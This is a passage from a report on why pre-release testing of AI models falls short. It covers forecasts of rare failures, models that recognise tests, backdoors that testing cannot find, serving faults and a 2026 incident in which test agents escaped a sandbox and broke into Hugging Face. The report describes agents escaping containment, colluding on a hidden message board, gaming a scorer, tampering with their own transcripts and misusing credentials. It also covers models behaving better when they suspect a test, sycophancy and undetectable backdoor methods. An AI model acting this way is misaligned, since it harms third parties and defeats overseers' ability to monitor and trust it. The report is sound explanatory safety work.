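2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each request. The developer can sample many answers and count the bad ones. For a particular harmful sentence, it can also calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities.
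3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line to rarer requests. To forecast the worst of n requests, set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods from records of ordinary years.

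A simplified example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. On the fitted line, the probability rises to its square root with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would therefore elicit the behavior 1% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 would elicit it 10% of the time. A developer that tried each of its 1,000 requests once would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

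Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000.

| | Their method | Simpler method (log-normal curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
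| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, so a request forecast to succeed once in 5,000 attempts might really succeed once in 100. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they reassure a developer that should be worried.

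The method also assumes that requests after release will be similar to those in the test. It accounts for a much larger number of requests, but not for different kinds. The misuse experiments assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, and most measured the probability of particular words instead of checking whether a whole answer was useful. For an agent, estimating how likely a single prompt is to produce the behavior being tested for may require repeating a long task thousands of times.

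Jones and colleagues cite an earlier, narrower study by Wu and Hilton (2024), which estimated how likely a model was to produce one specific token in response to artificial prompts. More recently, OpenAI has tried to make the test sample more realistic through what it calls deployment simulation, which uses anonymised conversations from real use. This helps cover requests that testers would not have thought of. But the model may notice that the situation is artificial if the simulated replies from tools contain inconsistencies, as OpenAI acknowledges in a post summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

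### Models that recognise a test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. More capable models are better at spotting invented data, odd replies from tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction, so the next generation of models may recognise that a test environment is artificial even if the previous generation treated it as real.

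AISI described its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic found something similar in its own tests. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 also stayed inside the sandbox more often than Mythos 5, but this may be partly because it suspected a test, and it is impossible to tell from the percentages alone whether it really improved.

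A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models therefore process the two kinds of prompt differently, though the difference might partly reflect wording or subject matter.

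If the 96% figure applied to a developer's 10,000 clean runs, the model would have suspected nothing in only about 400 of them. In the worst case, where suspicion completely changes how the model behaves, only those 400 would be evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.75%, or up to 75,000 failures in 10 million uses instead of 3,000. If suspicion makes no difference, all 10,000 runs still count. A developer therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour as well as how common it is.

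### How suspicion changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on how much testing before release can establish. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's tests in 2025 and generally behaved "unusually well" after doing so. A developer that relied on those tests would have overestimated how well the model behaves.

In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models all did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

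How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to explain the result. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly recognized it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting planted instructions. In that case, a model has a reason to ignore a warning, since the warning might be part of the attack. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

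Models may also misbehave in tests because they think nothing is at stake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise can do real damage. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

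Other studies suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less than these cases imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Frequent suspicion is therefore a reason to doubt a model's good behaviour in tests, but it doesn't show that the model was pretending.

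### How developers respond

OpenAI plans to make its tests more realistic as its models improve, and it also relies on other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, observation of models during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which agents with a large computing budget search for faults. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Such a search can uncover behaviour that a fixed test misses, but it does not show how common the behaviour is, because the agents deliberately seek it out.

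Anthropic encourages its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. If they did, recognising a test would not distort the results, so the company has to show that the models are consistent. One measure uses tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model became more or less careful, or how far to adjust their confidence in the other results.

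Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The result is promising because they knew what the hidden behaviour was and could confirm that the method revealed it. With an ordinary frontier model, nobody knows in advance what the method should reveal. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators may not have.

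Tests before release are sometimes inconclusive. An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk that alignment failures would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, even though outside testing had been consistent with its assessment.

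Developers can also rely less on testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection from training to release, including sandboxes, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. These layers can keep a fault that the tests missed from leading directly to harm, but only if they don't share the same weakness. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is being observed might pass both the tests and the monitoring.

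### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A dishonest trainer can hide a fault even in a model that cannot detect that it is being tested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). For example, a bank might pay an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications, and the company might want a secret way to get any application approved later.

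Their most general construction uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a signature in any realistic amount of time. The dishonest company adds a routine to the model that treats part of each application as a message and a signature. The model approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise gives its normal answer.

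The company can slightly change any application so that it carries a valid signature. The bank can only submit applications and read the answers, so it would have to forge a signature to find a case where the model misbehaves. If a random application has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of carrying a valid signature, a trillion random tests have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of including one. This method works for any machine learning model.

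Another result applies when the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. Some learning methods begin by transforming the input with random numbers. The dishonest company can choose these numbers so that they contain a backdoor but look random to anyone without the secret. It can do this even if the bank dictates the training method and the data. Finding the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

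Both results assume a malicious trainer, a tester with limited computing power and cryptography that nobody can break. Under those assumptions, no general test can certify that a classifier has no backdoor. This limit is stronger than the rule of three, because more testing does not help.

A bank can still accurately measure how a backdoored model treats ordinary applicants, because the model gives its normal answers to ordinary inputs. But the bank can't rule out that someone with the backdoor's secret key will get special treatment. Accidental faults have no secret key protecting them, so testers can find them if they try enough of the right situations.

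The proofs also don't cover every way of installing a backdoor. The signature-checking routine may be visible to someone who can inspect the model. The result for full inspection applies to particular learning methods based on random numbers, which differ from how developers train large language models. An attacker who only plants documents on the web lacks the dishonest company's control over the training process.

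A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proposed methods for doing this in a 2025 paper, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites. Testing is still worthwhile for a hospital that downloads an open-weight model from a developer it doesn't know, but the hospital also needs some reason to trust whoever trained the model.

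## Why the same model behaves differently from one deployment to another

A developer usually tests a model in a few configurations, but customers may run it in thousands. Even when the weights are identical, the instructions, tools, software and hardware around them also affect what the model does. A test result from one deployment can therefore be a poor guide to another, and a developer may be slow to notice a fault that affects only part of its service.

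### What can change while the weights stay the same

| What changes | How it alters behaviour |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) | It becomes part of the model's input, so it shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow |
| Tools | An agent with a command line can carry out an action that a chatbot can only describe |
| Harness | It controls how much of the earlier work the model sees, how long the model reasons and which outputs become actions |
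| Safeguards | Filters block some requests and actions, or hold them until a person approves |
| Numerical precision | Rounding to fewer digits slightly changes the token probabilities |
| Hardware | Different chips and compilers order and round the same calculations differently |
| Routing | A request may go to a differently configured server, or to a different model |

Rounding can change which token a model ranks highest. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the values between 2 and 4 are 1/64 apart. Scores of 2.500 and 2.505 therefore both round to 2.5, and the model may pick the token that a more precise calculation would have ranked second.

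To save memory and money, companies that host models often store each weight in only 8 or even 4 bits, which is called quantization. This changes the weights, although the service usually keeps the model's name.

### How much the harness can matter

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

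OpenAI does not give the two underlying rates. Suppose the model attacked infrastructure in 20% of runs without the production setup and in 0.2% with it. A developer that made 100 runs with the production setup would have about an 82% chance of seeing no attacks. It might conclude that the model was safe, which would be nearly right for ChatGPT's users but badly wrong for OpenAI's own researchers, who had been running the model without those protections.

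The result also doesn't apply to customers who build their own products on a model. They write their own system prompts and often their own harnesses, and some will be less careful than OpenAI. Because the comparison changed the harness and the instructions together, customers can't easily tell which part they would need to copy. A regulator would learn more about a model's dangerous tendencies by asking for separate figures for the developer's own products, outside customers and internal use than by asking for a single figure.

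### Faults that developers found late

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blames three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
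- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **A compiler fault.** In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed an older fault that sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic reversed the code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

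The routing fault lasted longest. Anthropic corrected it on 4 September but did not finish the repair on its own platform until 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

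The compiler fault was harder to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's benchmarks missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. For example, if a model normally scores 80% on a benchmark but 60% when requests go to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average to 79.84%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points, so nobody would notice a fall of 0.16 points. The developer would need about 250,000 questions to make the fall twice as large as the typical chance variation.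 It would also have to send the questions through the servers its customers use, which Anthropic now plans to do continuously.

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 had a different cause. The company had changed the model's weights but kept its name. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. After the April update, users found the model too flattering, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes it as supporting delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

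According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the update on 24 April and finished it the next day. By 27 April it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The fault therefore lasted about five days, far less than Anthropic's routing error, but it was in the default model of a very widely used product.

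OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. User approval is a weak check for sycophancy, since many people enjoy being agreed with. The training may have had the same weakness. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward, which had limited flattery.

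Both companies had comparable problems in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code that made it worse, while customers who reached the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) noticed nothing:

| Change | What went wrong | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | Users found the tool less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
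| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's pause | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
| A system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 | Coding quality fell | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic tested the word limits for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the tool. An unrelated change to the display also suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff did not see it even when they tried the version customers had. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use exactly the public version.

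After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. Months later, while investigating GPT-5.4, the company found that most of these mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality with its own system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

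During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures, and the habit spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but if a model gave slightly worse security advice under one customer's system prompt, the developer would have no single word to search for.

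### How an outsider can compare two services

Many customers use open-weight models through hosting companies and cannot see what those companies run. A host may have quantized the weights or switched to a cheaper model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed how to check this from the text alone:

1. Send the same prompts several times to the service and to a reference copy of the model.
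2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Average these counts for pairs of reference answers (R), pairs of service answers (S) and mixed pairs with one of each (M).
4. Calculate the distance D = R + S − 2M.
5. Mix up the labels "reference" and "service" at random many times, recalculating D each time. If the real D is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, the two services probably differ.

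If both run the same model, a mixed pair should match about as often as any other pair, so D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 120 positions on average, two service answers at 140 and a mixed pair at 90. Then D = 120 + 140 − 180 = 80, and shuffling shows whether chance could produce a gap that large. (The published formula also includes a scaling factor.)

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantization and for watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to text. The false-positive rate was 5%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision.

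Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services running versions of Meta's Llama models, which nine companies offered in summer 2024. To allow for legitimate differences in precision, they failed a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit reference. Eleven failed. Perplexity's services failed every test, while Azure's and Together's passed them all. The study discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure does not necessarily mean worse answers, because a service's distance from the reference was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming benchmark.

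Those models are now old, and later work has found a weakness in the test. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts and discourage repeated words, often without saying so. A test loose enough to allow these differences may also miss cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated an adapted version of the older test to accept these honest differences. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test never detected a host that answered 10% of them with a different model.

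TokenRhythm's alternative scores how surprising each answer is under the model that the host claims to run:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3, because if a tenth of the answers come from another model, some of them will stand out. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test setups, but it caught none in one setup where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also needs the weights of the model the service claims to run, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

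*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' official services for closed models with unofficial resellers, which offer cheaper access or serve countries where the developers do not sell. The researchers identified 17 such resellers in 187 research papers and examined three closely. Of 24 models offered by those three, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Some resold models also scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official versions, so a safety study that used them may describe the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a mismatch does not prove which model a reseller runs or that it meant to deceive.

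An outsider can also check whether a service has changed over time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper check that uses prompts where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model can change which one it outputs. It matched the accuracy of methods that need more access, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only the output text.

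A dishonest host can try to recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the right model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. Stronger proof needs the host's cooperation. With confidential computing, for example, the chip can prove which software it is running. The host and the checker can also use the same random seed when drawing tokens, which leaves the host little room to deviate. In *DiFR* (2025), this method reliably detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens.

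Passing any of these tests shows that two services usually give similar answers, but they could still differ in rare failures, which a few hundred requests are unlikely to trigger.

### Deployments the developer cannot observe

Outsiders can at least send requests to a public service, but once someone has downloaded a model's open weights, even the developer receives no requests or error messages from that copy. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, makes the copy's behaviour even harder to predict. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could often detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles, which were unrelated to that training.

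The developer of a closed model processes every request on its own service but may not keep it, because some business customers have contracts that require requests to be deleted quickly. An automatic filter can still check a request as it arrives, but nobody can review a deleted request when a problem emerges a month later. The developer also can't see who a reseller's customers are, because all their requests arrive under the reseller's account.

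Developers can be completely shut out of isolated government systems that run their models. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys Claude in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government's lawyers countered that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

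Each side's description suited its case. But if Anthropic's description is right, only the Pentagon can notice when Claude misbehaves on its network. Anthropic pointed out that the military can test its models before deploying them, which helps with faults that tests reveal. A law requiring developers to monitor every copy of a model or keep the power to shut it down would conflict with the isolation that makes such a network secure.

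There are good reasons for a developer not to see every conversation. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies paste in contracts and unreleased code. Deleting these conversations is the surest way to protect them from thieves and from misuse by the developer's own staff.

The safety argument for keeping records is that investigators can't examine records that have been deleted. Anthropic's privacy controls limited when its engineers could read conversations, and the company says this made the 2025 bugs harder to identify and reproduce. Reports that users chose to send in provided some of the missing information. The need for records is stronger when an agent damages a stranger's system, because the victim never agreed to have the records deleted.

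Developers can resolve part of the conflict by treating the content of a conversation separately from the technical details of how they served it. A log of the model version, system prompt version, server type and settings for each request reveals little about the user. In August 2025, a developer could have used such a log to identify which complaints came from misrouted requests. The log would not include an agent's actions, so the customer could keep the full record of those and release it after an incident. This works only if the customer agrees to release the record or the law requires it.

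### Who carries the EU's duties after a modification

When a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the EU's rules usually leave the duties of a model provider with the original developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot know that figure, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

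For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning it with 10²² operations may be enough to weaken its refusals, but that is 2,000 times below the limit. Above the limit, a company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

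The limit does not apply to the original developer. Any later training it does on a model always counts as part of that model's life cycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. An update like the one to GPT-4o would therefore not create a new model, and the developer would remain responsible for the updated version.

This leaves a gap for small modifications with large effects. The original developer may be unable to see a fine-tuned copy of its open weights, and the company that made the copy has no provider duties. However, the one-third figure is only an indication. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could try to apply it to a small but dangerous modification.

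It would be harder to apply to a company that leaves the weights unchanged but replaces the system prompt, adds tools or removes an approval step. These changes use no training compute and arguably do not modify the model, though OpenAI's test suggests that they can change its behaviour 100-fold. Unless the resulting product falls into one of the AI Act's high-risk categories, the company has few duties to test it.

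## The Hugging Face intrusion and the containment of models under test

Developers run some of their riskiest tests on models without the protections that customers' versions have. During such a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May, but the company did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended.

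### Why developers remove safeguards for tests

When developers test a model's hacking ability, they switch off the classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. If a classifier blocked the model's first attack, the test would show only that the filter works, not what an attacker could do after getting around it or stealing the model's weights. Developers may leave the model's own safety training in place. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's models kept that training in its tests but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

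With the filters off, the sandbox has to be the main protection. It should isolate the model's code from the rest of the host machine, from any network the testers have not approved, and from other runs of the test. Separating the runs matters because agents that can communicate share what they discover, including ways out of the sandbox.

In OpenAI's research environment, each run had its own container, a walled-off space on a shared machine. The containers for hacking tests had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, when agents needed to install software, they got it through Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages and keeps copies. Artifactory could therefore reach the internet on the agents' behalf. Many runs used the same Artifactory credential, and the program did not hide one agent's activity from another.

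### What the agents did and what OpenAI knew

The attack began in ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the model must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a flag. The earliest warning signs came from training runs on other tasks. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file; others found such notes and began exchanging messages | Nothing, as far as its report shows |
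| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory | After an alert, responders found that the run was using Artifactory as a message board and a stepping stone into the network; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
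| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory fail | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and let cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards | Nothing |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into the company's production systems | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | No major step reported | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
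| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert went off at 12:03; responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders shut the agents out | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies connected their investigations |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

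OpenAI did best at the first and last of the five steps from record to report, and its failures came in the middle three. It had enough records to reconstruct most of the attack, and it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

Detection failed completely from 8 to 13 July. Even the alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that attack did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the intruders. Hugging Face had already found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation.

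On 27 June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating and using a shared service to reach other systems, but the on-call staff failed to recognize that this was serious enough to stop the run. In early July, responders revoked credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found in Artifactory. That was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but the agents were still looking for a way out, and they reached the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming.

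The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had identified it in June. If they had known that agents had been cooperating for weeks to get around their restrictions, they would have had a reason to keep the tests switched off as well as repair the flaw in Artifactory.

The delay probably made the agents' behaviour worse too. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of forbidden communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply in one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The model had learned behaviour that staff might have stopped in May.

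On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Inside the message board

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6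 Sol.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But those that did were common enough for a modest spot check to find. Suppose there were 30,000 agents in total, which would put 4% of them on the board. The chance that 100 randomly chosen transcripts included at least one of them would be

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Reading the transcripts would have been the harder part, since many ran to millions of tokens.

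Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Most of their joint work went into finding a way to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

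OpenAI (2026) first gave a different account on 21 July, describing the models as trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The agents also became organised. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They went ahead because they thought it would help the group.

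In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents had altered the record of their own actions. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The researchers could not rule out having missed subtler changes.

OpenAI's report concludes that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a developer should keep its main record where the agent cannot change it, because otherwise a containment failure may also damage the evidence of what happened.

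The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so their investigation relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The researchers did not catch them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. The totals are therefore more reliable than the explanations of individual agents' motives.

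### Why the agents left their tasks

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

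(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. The benchmark includes such programs because it is not always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. The estimated share is larger than the share of tasks that no model has solved, so models may have found other routes to solve some tasks whose intended flaw is unusable.

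Agents given an impossible task can report failure instead of misbehaving. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. They also had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can use. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to explore its sandbox and join the board.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing of the surrounding systems increased during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

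The message board may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes the models generalised from this and began to improvise communication channels when the tool was switched off.

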